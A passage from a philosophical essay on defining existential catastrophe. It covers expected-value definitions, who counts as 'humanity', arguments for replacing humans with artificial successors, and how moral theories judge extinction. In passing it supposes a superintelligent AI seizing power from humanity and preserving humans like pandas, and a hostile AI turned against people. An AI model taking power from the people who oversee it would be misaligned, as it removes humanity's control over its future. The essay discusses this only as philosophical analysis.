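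Greaves tests her definition on a similar case, *Secret lock-in*. A dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI has made the regime impossible to remove, and only its inner circle knows this. Suppose the public then finds out. It seems that the takeover was the existential catastrophe and the discovery only informed people of it.

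Whether the formula gives this verdict depends on how we calculate E(C), the expected value of the future if the event occurs. One method is *conditioning*, which means treating the event as new evidence and updating every probability accordingly. The other is *counterfactual imaging*, which means working out what would happen if the event occurred, while holding fixed everything it would not cause.

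Suppose that before the discovery people think there is a 10 per cent chance that the regime is permanent. The future is worth 2 if the regime is permanent and 80 if it is not, so the expected value is 72.2. Given the discovery, the probability of permanence rises to, say, 99 per cent. The expected value falls to 2.78, again a loss of 96 per cent, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe.

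Imaging gives a different answer because the discovery does not cause the regime to be permanent. Similarly, a falling barometer needle is good evidence of a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand would not cause one. The probability of permanence therefore stays at 10 per cent, and expected value stays at 72.2. In the other 90 per cent of cases, the method requires us to imagine, oddly, that people find convincing but misleading evidence.

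Greaves compares this with Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. Taking only the closed box is excellent evidence that the million is there, but doesn't cause it to be there. People who think you should take both boxes therefore want a way of evaluating actions that ignores what an action is merely evidence for, and imaging provides one.

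She thinks this makes little practical difference. Calling the discovery a catastrophe would not lead us to waste resources on preventing it, because there is plausibly no way to make bad news about the regime less likely without also making good news less likely. She still prefers imaging because it fits the intuition that the discovery is only evidence. That intuition depends on the discovery having no effects of its own. If the evidence were wrong and caused the resistance to disband, it could destroy a real chance of escape, and imaging would correctly count that loss.

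### Whose probabilities?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord tried to avoid the problem of bad news by using objective probabilities, which don't change when people learn something. One of them gave this reason in the online discussion. When asked where such probabilities come from, he suggested something like an average over many hypothetical observers, but he had not worked the idea out. He thought it might be enough, to define existential risk, to imagine an outside observer who is well informed but does not know everything. A sceptical reader replied that averaging subjective guesses could hardly produce anything objective.

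Greaves considers a more developed version, which uses chances at a larger scale than those of fundamental physics. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the actual future had a fundamental probability of 1 all along, and nothing could ever lower the future's expected value. But we can still talk sensibly about larger-scale chances. A fair coin has an even chance of landing heads whether or not physics is deterministic, and President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". This approach gives the right answer in Secret lock-in without imaging, because the regime's chance of lasting was already close to 1 before anyone found out.

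It is hard to choose the right scale for measuring these chances. The same event might have different chances in chemistry, psychology and political science, and it isn't obvious which should determine whether something is an existential catastrophe. Another problem is that a comet's orbit could make its impact nearly certain thousands of years in advance. The objective chance of survival would then have collapsed long before the comet hit, and the impact itself would barely reduce it. This implies that the impact was not the catastrophe even though it killed everyone, which would be very strange.

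Greaves therefore leans towards *evidential* probabilities, the degrees of confidence that a person's evidence supports. These give the natural answer about the comet, because until people know it is coming, the impact would be a huge loss relative to what they had reason to expect. But they make past events harder to classify. If a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everyone has known about it since, the evidence in 2023 already includes the takeover. Adding it again changes nothing, so it doesn't seem to count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves suggests judging the takeover by the evidence available before it happened. This is sensible, but it makes whether something is an existential catastrophe depend on whose evidence we use and when.

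### The opposite of a catastrophe

Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly increases the future's expected value an *existential eucatastrophe*, the opposite of an event that destroys most of that value. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's examples include the origin of life and, to the extent that they were not inevitable, the rise of multicellular life and intelligence. They call the chance of an existential eucatastrophe *existential hope*.

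The idea also helps with the escape hatch. If people overthrow the dictatorship and restore humanity's earlier prospects, expected value rises from 2.98 back to 80. We can then say that an existential catastrophe happened and an existential eucatastrophe later made up for it, without having to decide in retrospect that the takeover was harmless.

Greaves holds that a eucatastrophe must increase expected value by an amount comparable to or greater than what humanity's future is already worth. This makes existential catastrophe and eucatastrophe less symmetrical than they look. Suppose the future would be worth 100 if humanity achieved a certain goal and 10 if it failed. If the chance of success is 50 per cent, the expected value is 55. Success would add 45 and failure would remove 45, which is about 82 per cent of the expected value in each case. On a threshold of 50 per cent, failure is therefore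 an existential catastrophe and success is plausibly an existential eucatastrophe. Any increase in the chance of success both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope.

If success is already 95 per cent likely, the expected value is 95.5. Success then adds less than 5 per cent to that value, while failure removes about 90 per cent, so failure is still a catastrophe but success is only what everyone expected. The room for existential hope therefore depends on how optimistic we are to begin with.

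One reader of the 2015 report worried that the new term would encourage people to pursue their own "personal eucatastrophes" instead of cooperating to reduce risk. One of its authors replied that too much attention to risks might lead people to tackle each threat directly when aiming for a good intermediate state would be better. The reader's worry seems reasonable where values differ, since people who disagree about which triumph to aim for can often still agree on a disaster to avoid. But the formula uses the same value judgements to identify both disasters and triumphs.

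### What the definition needs

If potential means expected value, the definition is coherent and potential can be lost. But applying the definition requires a threshold, a *value function* for how good each possible future would be, and a *probability function* for how likely each one is.

The value function matters most for neutrality. Cotton-Barratt and Ord define "value" as whatever we care about and want in the world. In the online discussion, one reader objected that their definition seemed to rely on something close to utilitarianism, while the older ones did not. One of the authors replied that the verdict depends on the moral framework, which he thought appropriate, but that the definition doesn't require any particular framework. He is right that the value need not be welfare, and Greaves also allows other kinds of value to count. But to use the formula, people must say *how much*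 better one future is than another. Someone who thinks that freedom and happiness can't be measured on a single scale will struggle to do that, whatever they think of utilitarianism.

Two people who apply the concept of potential to the same facts may reach opposite conclusions. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that humanity will settle the galaxy, a 20 per cent chance that it will live contentedly on Earth for a billion years, and a 20 per cent chance that it will soon die out. A world government then permanently bans settling space. The ban raises the chance of a long, contented life on Earth to 90 per cent and reduces the chance of early extinction to 10 per cent.

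A totalist who values the galactic future at 100 might value the contented Earth at almost nothing, because far fewer people would live there. For her, the ban reduces expected value from about 60 to nearly 0 and is clearly an existential catastrophe. Someone who values the contented Earth at 90 calculates that the ban raises expected value from 78 to 81. They agree about every probability, and both understand the definition.

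Probabilities can matter just as much. A reader of the 2015 report pointed out that a small chance of something enormously good can dominate an expected value. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a future worth a million and a 99 per cent chance of one worth 100, the expected value is 10,099. An event that made a future worth 100 certain would remove 99 per cent of that expected value, even though the most likely future would be no worse. A co-author of the report accepted this and said that Bostrom seemed to have such a case in mind, with space settlement as the small chance. Anyone who thinks that the chance is one in a billion, or that settling space would be only slightly better than staying at home, will not consider losing that chance a catastrophe.

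Cremer and Kemp describe expected-value definitions as more abstract but very similar versions of Bostrom's. That is fair if the people using these definitions supply Bostrom's values, as they often do. But the definitions would work equally well for someone who thought the contented Earth was the best future available.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as a "family of endpoints" and separates biological survival, the capacity for civilisation, and people's meaningful influence over their future. For example, a large and healthy population could permanently lose its influence, while the few survivors of a disaster might still be able to rebuild. Assessing these outcomes separately gives more information about what has gone wrong than a single number does. But the paper keeps the older vocabulary when it defines existential AI risk as the destruction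 or drastic curtailment of humanity's "future potential". Deciding whether a healthy population without influence has lost that much potential requires weighing health against influence.

MacAskill and Assadi also keep Bostrom's wording in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), but they ask why only "drastic" losses of potential should matter. The same question applies to Greaves's threshold, which defines existential catastrophes but gives no reason to deal with them first. With α at 50 per cent, an event that removed 40 per cent of expected value would not count. In the original example, preventing such an event would save 32 points if it were otherwise certain, while eliminating a 1 per cent risk of the takeover would save only about 0.8.

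## Who counts as "humanity"?

To calculate the expected value of humanity's future, one has to know whose future to count. Bostrom, Ord and Greaves all want a definition of humanity that isn't limited to *Homo sapiens*, so that humanity could survive a change of species. They use different properties to decide which successors qualify.

### The trouble with *Homo sapiens*

Torres observed in 2015 that many people use "existential risk" simply to mean a threat to our species, and cited the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as an example. This usage has the advantage of being objective, because a biologist wouldn't need a view on what makes life valuable to determine whether any *Homo sapiens* were left.

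Torres imagines that over millions of years natural selection turns us into a new species, *Gedanken experimentus*, whose members are wiser, fitter, more intelligent and more altruistic than we are. Nobody has to die early for this to happen, but eventually no *Homo sapiens* are left. A species-based definition of humanity counts this as an existential catastrophe, which Torres calls the Problem of Good Extinction.

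Bostrom likewise holds that it need not be a catastrophe if we evolve or modify ourselves until we could no longer have interbred with today's humans. He sees no reason to think the biological concept of a species matches what we have reason to value. This seems right, since it would be strange if the value of the whole future depended on whether our descendants could have interbred with us.

Without the species criterion, however, "human extinction" becomes ambiguous. In an article for Salon (2023), Torres distinguished *terminal* extinction, in which our species dies out forever, from *final* extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. A pandemic that killed everyone tomorrow would be both, whereas the slow arrival of *Gedanken experimentus* would be only terminal. Two people who say they want to prevent human extinction may therefore want to prevent different things.

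### Intelligence, moral agency and sentience

Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, and "intelligent" as capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. Torres raised a case against the 2002 definition in which humans die out in a volcanic winter that lasts for decades, but chimpanzees survive. Chimpanzees are surely intelligent in some sense, and Torres asked whether it was too anthropocentric to leave them out. Bostrom's definition of "intelligent", which came later, helps with this case by excluding chimpanzees.

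Bostrom considers the possibility that a new intelligent species will evolve after humans go extinct, while the Earth is still habitable. He notes that this is less likely if the catastrophe also kills the great apes. He would still count our extinction as an existential catastrophe, and adds that the new species might lack the qualities we have reason to value. But read literally, his definition of humanity seems to include that species, since it would be intelligent and would come from Earth. Convergence Analysis quotes his earlier remark that the fate of such a species "would not strictly be part of the future of humanity", and prefers to speak of humanity "or its descendants".

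It isn't obvious why descent should matter if species membership doesn't. A civilisation descended from chimpanzees could have every virtue of *Gedanken experimentus* and differ only in its ancestry. The best defence of using descent is probably the practical one that we have some influence over what our own descendants will be like, and can't count on evolution to replace us with anything as good.

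Ord focuses on humans because of their moral agency. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he denies that only humans count, but says they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and can "examine the world and decide to do what is best". If humanity fails, he says, this capacity will vanish from the world. He uses "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to.

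Moral agents might also arise independently of us, on other planets or on an Earth that humans had left. Convergence Analysis considers but rejects defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of the potential for value in the universe, because the death of every human might then not count if aliens were about to fill our part of the galaxy with something equally good. It keeps Ord's definition and accepts the odd consequence that how bad an existential catastrophe is depends partly on what unrelated moral agents would do in our absence.

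Greaves gives two reasons why humans are special from an impartial point of view. They have a greater capacity for well-being than members of most other species, and their intelligence has allowed them to raise their numbers and living standards and perhaps one day to settle space. A successor with both properties could replace us without any catastrophe. If existential catastrophe were defined purely as extinction, she thinks the best definition would be the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Settlers who outlive the Earth would count as "Earth-originating", but unrelated aliens would not, so their survival couldn't make up for our loss.

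The table applies these criteria to some difficult cases and asks whether "humanity" would survive.

| Case | *Homo sapiens* | Earth-originating intelligent life | Moral agents | Intelligent and sentient life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only chimpanzees outlive us | No | No | No | No |
| Wiser descendants of another species | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wealthy machines without consciousness | No | Yes | Disputed | No |
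| An AI rules and conserves some humans | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An unconscious AI creates many happy beings | No | Yes | Disputed | Only if the new beings are also intelligent |

### Machines without consciousness

In Bostrom's example of unconscious machines replacing biological minds, humanity has not gone extinct by his own definition, because the machines are intelligent and originated on Earth. He also allows that a machine civilisation could count as technologically mature. He therefore has to judge that the machines' future has little value to classify the case as a catastrophe. Greaves includes this value judgement in the definition itself by requiring sentience, and so can call the same event an extinction.

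The implications of Ord's criterion are less clear, because people disagree about whether something that feels nothing can respond to moral reasons. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) claims that it can't. On this view, a machine without a central nervous system will never feel anything or truly appreciate the effects of its actions, and so will never develop a lasting ethics. Someone might reply that a machine that reliably weighed moral arguments and acted on the best of them would be responding to reasons, even if it felt nothing.

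*AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a philosophical commentary from 2024, takes seriously the possibility that unconscious successors could have good lives. If well-being includes knowledge, virtue, relationships or the satisfaction of desires, and none of these requires experience, an unconscious machine could have them. A person might even survive as such a machine if survival requires only a chain of connected memories, beliefs and desires, and these are just ways of processing information.

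The commentary argues against this with two examples. It suggests that few of us would want extra decades of life in a state like sleepwalking, even if we gained encyclopaedic knowledge or became superb pianists. It also describes a world of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, that take science and culture to new heights while no conscious being notices. The sleepwalking example is good evidence that most people wouldn't want such a life for themselves. It is weaker evidence that the world of AlphaZeros would be worthless, since someone who values discovery for its own sake could still prefer it to a dead planet.

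### Pandas, zealots and happy beings

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi describe a superintelligent AI that takes power from humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* "as we have done with giant pandas". Humanity survives by all four criteria in the table, and someone who cared only about the species continuing would have what they wanted. MacAskill and Assadi still call this an existential catastrophe, because humanity has lost nearly everything it might have achieved.

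The same paper observes that extinction is not sufficient for existential catastrophe either. If an AI killed every human and carried on, what the paper calls "human-originating civilization" would continue. A principle of only keeping that civilisation going would not support work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), although Ord ranks it as the highest priority.

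Torres gives a more vivid version of this problem. Suppose scientists copy the mind of a religious extremist onto a computer. The copy multiplies, and the resulting population makes itself superintelligent without losing its beliefs. These beings kill all humans, settle the cosmos and live happily from then on. Intelligent life from Earth survives and, if potential means growth and technological progress, fulfils much of its potential. The 2002 definition therefore seems to imply that no existential catastrophe has happened, even though every human has been murdered. Torres calls this the Problem of Bad Extinction.

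Torres tentatively proposes that an existential catastrophe is one that strikes our current population "or any future population that we care about". This gives the right answer about the zealots, who murder the current population, and about *Gedanken experimentus*, which we would presumably be glad to become. But it does so by putting our values into the definition, and it doesn't specify who "we" are. The extremist's fellow believers, for example, might care very much about the superintelligent zealots.

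Greaves considers an AI that replaces humanity and then creates large numbers of beings with high welfare. She says this need not be an existential catastrophe, even though the AI is not sentient. She ultimately wants there to be many beings with good lives throughout the long future, and an intelligent, sentient species is just one way to bring that about.

Ord has reason to see this case differently. If the new beings are contented but can't think about right and wrong, and the AI maintains them only because someone programmed it to, then nobody is left who can examine the world and decide to do what is best. This outcome achieves Greaves's aim but loses the capacity that Ord wanted to protect. To decide between the two views, we need to know whether a successor is valuable for how well its life goes or for what it can choose to do.

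### Keeping humanity human

Bostrom allows for humanity to change, and he also thinks that permanently ruling out such change might itself be an existential catastrophe. This makes sense if most of the future's value depends on minds and bodies very different from ours. An unbreakable worldwide ban on enhancement would then destroy that value, even if everyone living under it was happy.

Someone who values the human form of life for its own sake will see such a ban as a safeguard. An essay published by Berfrois argues that keeping humanity human should be as central to longtermism as reducing existential risk. It points to Pompeii, where the humorous graffiti, election posters and "beware of dog" signs show us people we recognise. The essay argues that we must not break our connection to them, both because humanity has moral value as humanity and because we can't make moral judgements about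 inhuman futures anyway. It also concedes that what counts as human is very subjective.

The claim about moral judgement seems too strong, since we can judge that endless agony would be bad for a mind quite unlike ours. The claim that humanity is valuable in itself is harder to dismiss, but the Pompeii example doesn't tie that value to our species. We recognise the people of Pompeii through their jokes and pets, which *Gedanken experimentus* might also have. A totalitarian regime could eliminate humour and family life among people who were still biologically human, and we might find those people harder to recognise.

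The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes, offers a version of the idea that doesn't depend on biology. Adams sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project that includes the search for justice and knowledge, particular cultural traditions, and our hopes for our children and grandchildren. Continuity with the past matters to this project, as it does to a single person's life. Bostrom cites Adams to show that non-utilitarians also have reason to prevent existential catastrophe. Adams's view also suggests a stricter test for successors than Bostrom's definition. A machine civilisation that kept up our arguments and traditions might pass, but much happier beings who had never heard of us would probably fail.

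### The case for replacement

The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that the human race would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but he didn't think of this as oblivion. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, an essay in The New Atlantis, opens by quoting his prediction, and its subtitle refers to "the project to make human beings extinct".

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that we should deliberately replace humanity with artificial beings. He assumes we will be able to build artificial minds with any morally relevant capacity we like, including consciousness, love and artistic insight. He also assumes it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy.

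His moral premise is that if we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations with comparatively little sacrifice, we should, even if this changes who will exist. He defends it by starting from a more widely accepted claim, that we shouldn't enrich ourselves in ways that harm future generations far more than they benefit us. Suppose we keep polluting for profit, and people suffer from the warming centuries later. A different policy would have led different couples to have children, so these particular people might never have existed. They can't complain that we made them worse off, yet most of us think we did wrong.

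Shiller doesn't see how we could have a duty not to make the future worse without also having a reason to make it better. When our choice determines who will exist, neither option lowers any particular person's welfare, so we can only compare overall levels of welfare. Almost any major policy will have both good and bad effects in the far future, and if only the bad effects counted, we could hardly do anything.

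Shiller argues that human lives are far from the best possible, and that they use land, energy and materials that could support better artificial lives. Once we can create such lives, he says, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" to make room for them. He does not want anyone to be killed or forced to give up having children. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial successors for company. He leaves open whether this would be a duty or just the decent thing to do.

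If Shiller's assumptions are right, the planned human extinction he describes would not be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense or Greaves's. A permanent decision against building successors might be one, if it lost most of the value the future could have had. Someone who identifies humanity with *Homo sapiens* would count the extinction as an existential catastrophe, but not the decision against building successors.

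### Objections to replacement

Shiller answers three objections. The first is that human imperfections give life depth. He replies that we could design artificial beings with whatever imperfections are good for them, and that we are unlikely to have exactly the right ones ourselves. The second is that we should perfect humans instead. He replies that starting from scratch will probably be easier, and that human bodies would still need a lot of food and space. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial beings could be more diverse than we are, and that we could keep "a token number of human beings" in small communities.

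This last suggestion closely resembles MacAskill and Assadi's panda case. The humans in both cases might live exactly the same way. Shiller considers the outcome acceptable because he assumes the beings outside the human communities are flourishing, while MacAskill and Assadi assume the AI has created almost nothing of value there.

Shiller admits that readers could take his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. He thinks a sceptic could deny that we can create artificial minds or know that we have done so, argue that humans have some irreplaceable value, or hold that we owe little to future generations. He finds it ad hoc to treat naturalness as the irreplaceable value, and compares attachment to our species with bias in favour of one's own sex or race.

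The comparison with racism is too quick. A parent who cares more about their own child than about a happier stranger isn't prejudiced, because the relationship gives them a reason. Loyalty to Adams's human project may be similar. It may also count against Shiller's claim that we would lose little by being replaced. If many people's work and hopes make sense to them only because human life will go on, its planned end could take away much of what they live for.

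In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher gives a reason to think this loss could be small. He argues that our lives can gain meaning from a "collective afterlife", human-like lives that continue in the universe after we die, and that artificial offspring could provide one. That might comfort a scientist whose robot successors will continue her research, but it would do less for someone whose hopes are for her grandchildren. His argument also supports creating artificial offspring alongside humans just as well as replacing humans with them.

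Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça make a more cautious proposal, to prepare AI successors as insurance in case climate change or a pandemic wipes us out. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on their proposal, replies that the same effort might do more good by preventing extinction, and that a superintelligent AI that had turned against us could interfere with the plan. If a network of friendly AIs could stop it, that network should also have been able to stop it from killing us. The hostile AI would not be a promising successor either, since its makers would have designed it as a tool. Still, the commentary accepts that a world of conscious AIs with our better qualities could be valuable, so its disagreement is mainly about priorities and consciousness.

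*The human biological advantage over AI* says that AI systems may become self-aware but could never have emotions. If it is right, Shiller's argument fails, because he assumes that artificial beings could feel love and joy. But Shiller points out that artificial components already replicate some of what neurons do, and if they could replicate all of it, the resulting being would behave just as we do. He grants that people could still debate whether it had experiences. To show that it had none, one would have to show that feeling depends on biological tissue itself and not on what the tissue does.

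In other recent disagreements, some people assume that AI could continue something worth continuing. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of speakers' arguments about AI risk, identifies four who argue that AI could carry life from Earth into space, where fragile biological humans might not survive. One such argument is that AI missions could carry a time capsule of human knowledge and DNA, preserving something of humanity even if everyone on Earth died. Greaves's criterion would not count the capsule as survival unless somebody used it to create new sentient beings.

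*Eigenism* (2026) opposes replacement without favouring biological life. It gives most moral weight to individuals, human or artificial, who bring something irreplaceable to their community, and uses the *Shapley value* from game theory to explain why this prevents replacement. A member's Shapley value is the value they add when they join the group, averaged over every possible order in which members could join. If a community gains 10 units of value from having at least one AI of a certain type, a single such AI has a Shapley value of 10. A million identical copies would split those 10 units equally, so each would have a value of 0.00001. A person who adds 10 units that nobody else could provide still has a value of 10, however many copies arrive.

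This is an effective reply to anyone who wants to replace a billion joyful humans with a vast number of generic AIs because the total welfare would be greater. It is less effective against Shiller, who agrees that a world of identical creatures would lose something and proposes varied ones with better lives than ours. It also measures what individuals contribute to an existing community, while Shiller cares about how good a life is for whoever lives it. An AI might add almost nothing to the community and still have an excellent life. *Eigenism* would restrict AIs' autonomy until the community had assimilated them, which protects existing social relationships but gives current members a good deal of power over the newcomers.

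### Where do other animals stand?

No other animal now on Earth belongs to "humanity" on any of these definitions. Still, Ord says that the value of our actions depends partly on their effects on non-humans, and Bostrom allows that we may have responsibilities to animals. On these views, animals can't pursue humanity's potential themselves, but what happens to them helps determine how much that potential is worth.

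Greaves measures the value of humanity's future by what the world would lose if humanity painlessly went extinct. If human lives are worth 100 and the farming that feeds them causes suffering worth −30, humanity's future is worth 70. If people also rescue wild animals from suffering worth −20, it rises to 90. Whales that would be just as happy without us don't change the total.

Animals that we never affect can still change the result of her formula, which compares an event's total effect on expected value with the loss from human extinction. Suppose the lives of deep-sea creatures are worth 200 whatever humans do, and an undersea eruption would permanently wipe them out. Losing 200 is far more than 90 per cent of humanity's 70, so the eruption would be an existential catastrophe even if every human were safe. Someone who believes the category should cover any large enough loss might welcome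 this result, but someone who thinks it concerns humanity's prospects would have to count only losses of value that depends on humanity.

The benchmark stops working if humans harm animals so much that our extinction would be no loss overall. For people who hold this view, Greaves suggests measuring the scale of a catastrophe against the intrinsic value of human lives alone. They could then still call a permanent global tyranny an existential catastrophe, but the new benchmark would leave out the animal suffering that made them reject the original.

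People who care about animals can also disagree about whether animals should have a future. Shiller says in a footnote that it would be about as plausible to replace *all* animal life on Earth with artificial creatures, since this would end wild animals' suffering. A conservationist who wants whales to exist in a thousand years would consider that a disaster, even if each whale's replacement had a better life.

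## Do moral theories agree that human extinction would be bad?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost anyone would rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between peace and the first war, or between the first war and the second. He expected most people to choose the first difference, which accounts for nearly all the deaths. He thought the second was "very much greater", because survivors could rebuild, and civilisation might then last for most of the billion years in which the Earth stays habitable, making its history so far a tiny fraction of the whole.

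Bostrom quotes Parfit's comparison in his 2013 paper, but he thinks people who reject Parfit's answer can also want to prevent existential catastrophe. He considers several outlooks besides utilitarianism and concludes that many of them "concur in their support" for reducing the risk. Parfit's question is a good test of this claim. On any decent moral theory, a war that kills everyone is wrong, since wars that kill far fewer are also wrong. But the theories differ on whether the death of the last 1 per cent makes a special difference, and why.

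### How people answer Parfit's question

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of the question to the public. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers wrote "no catastrophe" instead of "peace", which has pleasant associations, and didn't specify the kind of catastrophe. They chose 80 per cent instead of 99 to make recovery more believable. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying, or between 80 per cent and everyone dying. The researchers describe people who chose the second difference as finding extinction *uniquely bad*.

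The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to one of five versions. The first was the plain question. In the second, the victims were zebras, and in the third, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. The fourth included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, including the chance of recovery if anyone survived. In the fifth, participants read that if humanity survived, it would go on for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression. The researchers repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans, and the plain and utopian versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table shows how many of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

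| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | Committed to reducing existential risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about what most people believe. Schubert and colleagues think the plain question makes people focus on the victims, since more participants looked beyond the immediate harm when the victims were zebras or when people were sterilized rather than killed. Among the Americans, though, the increase for sterilization was too small to rule out chance. Schubert and colleagues suggest that more careful thought might bring people round to Parfit's view, and they found that participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to share it. This correlation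 is suggestive, but it doesn't establish who is right.

The utopian version had the largest effect but is the hardest to interpret, because it told participants both that the future would be wonderful and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Someone who cared about the happy people who would never exist would give the same answer as someone who cared only about losing knowledge and culture. In a separate survey, the same researchers asked 183 Americans about the idea that extra happy people make the world better. The average response was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral, although 78 per cent of the respondents said extinction would be bad.

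The reasons people give for thinking human extinction would be bad are similarly mixed. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), participants most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. A totalist, a contractualist and someone who felt a duty to their ancestors could each agree with at least one of these reasons.

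### Counting the missing lives

Totalists have the simplest explanation of why the last step is so large. With eight billion people alive, the war that kills 99 per cent causes about 7.9 billion deaths. Killing the remaining 80 million also prevents all later lives, which could number 10¹⁶ on Bostrom's lowest estimate. On that estimate, the step to extinction is more than a million times as large as the step from peace.

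Totalists supply the strongest reason for treating extinction as uniquely bad, but that reason holds only if human life will be worth living on the whole. A totalist who expected most future lives to contain more misery than happiness would have to conclude that extinction would be an improvement, apart from the deaths themselves.

On a person-affecting view, the people who would never be born don't count as a loss. A war that kills everyone is worse than one that kills 99 per cent of people because 80 million more people die, so the difference between the two wars is about a hundredth of the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. Extinction would still be one of the worst things that could happen, but saving 100 million people from an ordinary pandemic would do slightly more good than reducing the war's death toll from everyone to 99 per cent.

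James Lenman's *On Becoming Extinct* (2002) also plays down the badness of extinction, but for different reasons. Humanity is certain to die out eventually, and Lenman asks why, from an impartial standpoint outside time, it should be better for this to happen later. A totalist would answer that more people would live, but Lenman doubts that it matters how many people there are. Another answer is that an early end would spoil the shape of human history, as stopping in the middle of a chapter would spoil a novel. Lenman replies that human history has no natural shape. He thinks that we have reasons to care about the next few generations, but that these come from our own attachments and don't show that the universe would go better if humanity ended in the year 100,000 instead of the year 10,000.

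Bostrom mentions Lenman only in a note, as someone who thinks it largely doesn't matter when humanity goes extinct, provided it isn't too soon. But in the main text Bostrom appeals to the "great epic of human civilization" and says it is clearly far from a natural end, which is the kind of claim Lenman rejects. Lenman has the stronger position here, because nobody can say what the natural end of human history would be. His argument is weaker against the view that some good things take time. A human history that ended before anyone abolished slavery would have been worse than one that ended afterwards, even if the same number of people had lived in both. If comparable improvements lie ahead, they give us a reason to prefer a later end that doesn't depend on how many people live or on history having a narrative shape. But this reason does depend on progress, so it doesn't support adding another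 million years without improvement.

### Complaints that living people could make

In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns approaches the question through the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism. On this view, an act is wrong if every set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. The grounds for rejecting a principle must be personal, which means they must concern how it would affect some individual.

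She considers four things that might make it wrong to cause or allow extinction:

- It would prevent a great many people from existing.
- It would destroy the only known intelligent life, along with its civilisation and intellectual progress.
- People would suffer physically or die early.
- People would suffer psychologically, for instance from knowing that they were the last.

People who never exist can't reject anything. The loss of intelligent life and civilisation isn't in itself a complaint on any individual's behalf. That leaves physical and psychological harm to people alive at the time, which Finneron-Burns thinks can make extinction wrong. This harm is enough to condemn extinction in almost any realistic case. But if everyone freely chose not to have children and lived contentedly to the end, nobody would have a complaint, so on her account nobody would have done wrong.

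Contractualists of this kind also have trouble with Parfit's question because they usually compare individual complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. Someone who dies in the war that kills everyone has much the same complaint as someone who dies in the other war. These contractualists can therefore say that both wars would be terribly wrong, but they can't easily say that one of the steps between Parfit's outcomes is a hundred times bigger than the other.

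The strength of the psychological complaint depends on how much we rely on there being people after us, and Samuel Scheffler argues that we rely on them a great deal. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal old age but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He also discusses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile but nobody's life is cut short. He thinks that in either case most of us would be dismayed and many of our activities would come to seem pointless. A scientist trying to cure cancer might see no reason to continue if the cure was decades away. Someone working to reform an institution or keep up a tradition might feel the same.

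Scheffler concludes that in some ways the existence of future people matters more to us than our own survival, since we can live with knowing that we will die but would struggle to live with knowing that nobody would follow us. The "collective afterlife" in Danaher's argument for artificial offspring comes from this idea. Scheffler's idea allows someone with a person-affecting view to take extinction by infertility very seriously, because such an extinction would do great damage to the lives of people who already exist.

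Scheffler's conjecture about how people would react is plausible, though nobody can test it properly. But we know that humanity will end at some point, and most of us carry on without distress. Scheffler discusses a scene in the film *Annie Hall* in which a boy stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because the end is so far away. We seem to need successors for a long time, but a few thousand years would probably be enough. Scheffler can therefore explain why extinction next century would be dreadful for us, but he gives us little basis for judging whether humanity should last a billion years or settle the galaxy.

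If an asteroid caused extinction without warning, nobody would have time to despair. One could still argue that extinction would make people's lives go worse by making their work futile, since a cancer researcher wants to cure people and not merely to believe that she will. That seems right, but this loss differs in kind from the despair Scheffler describes, and people who think that only experiences affect how well a life goes will not accept that it is a loss.

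### Humanity as something worth keeping

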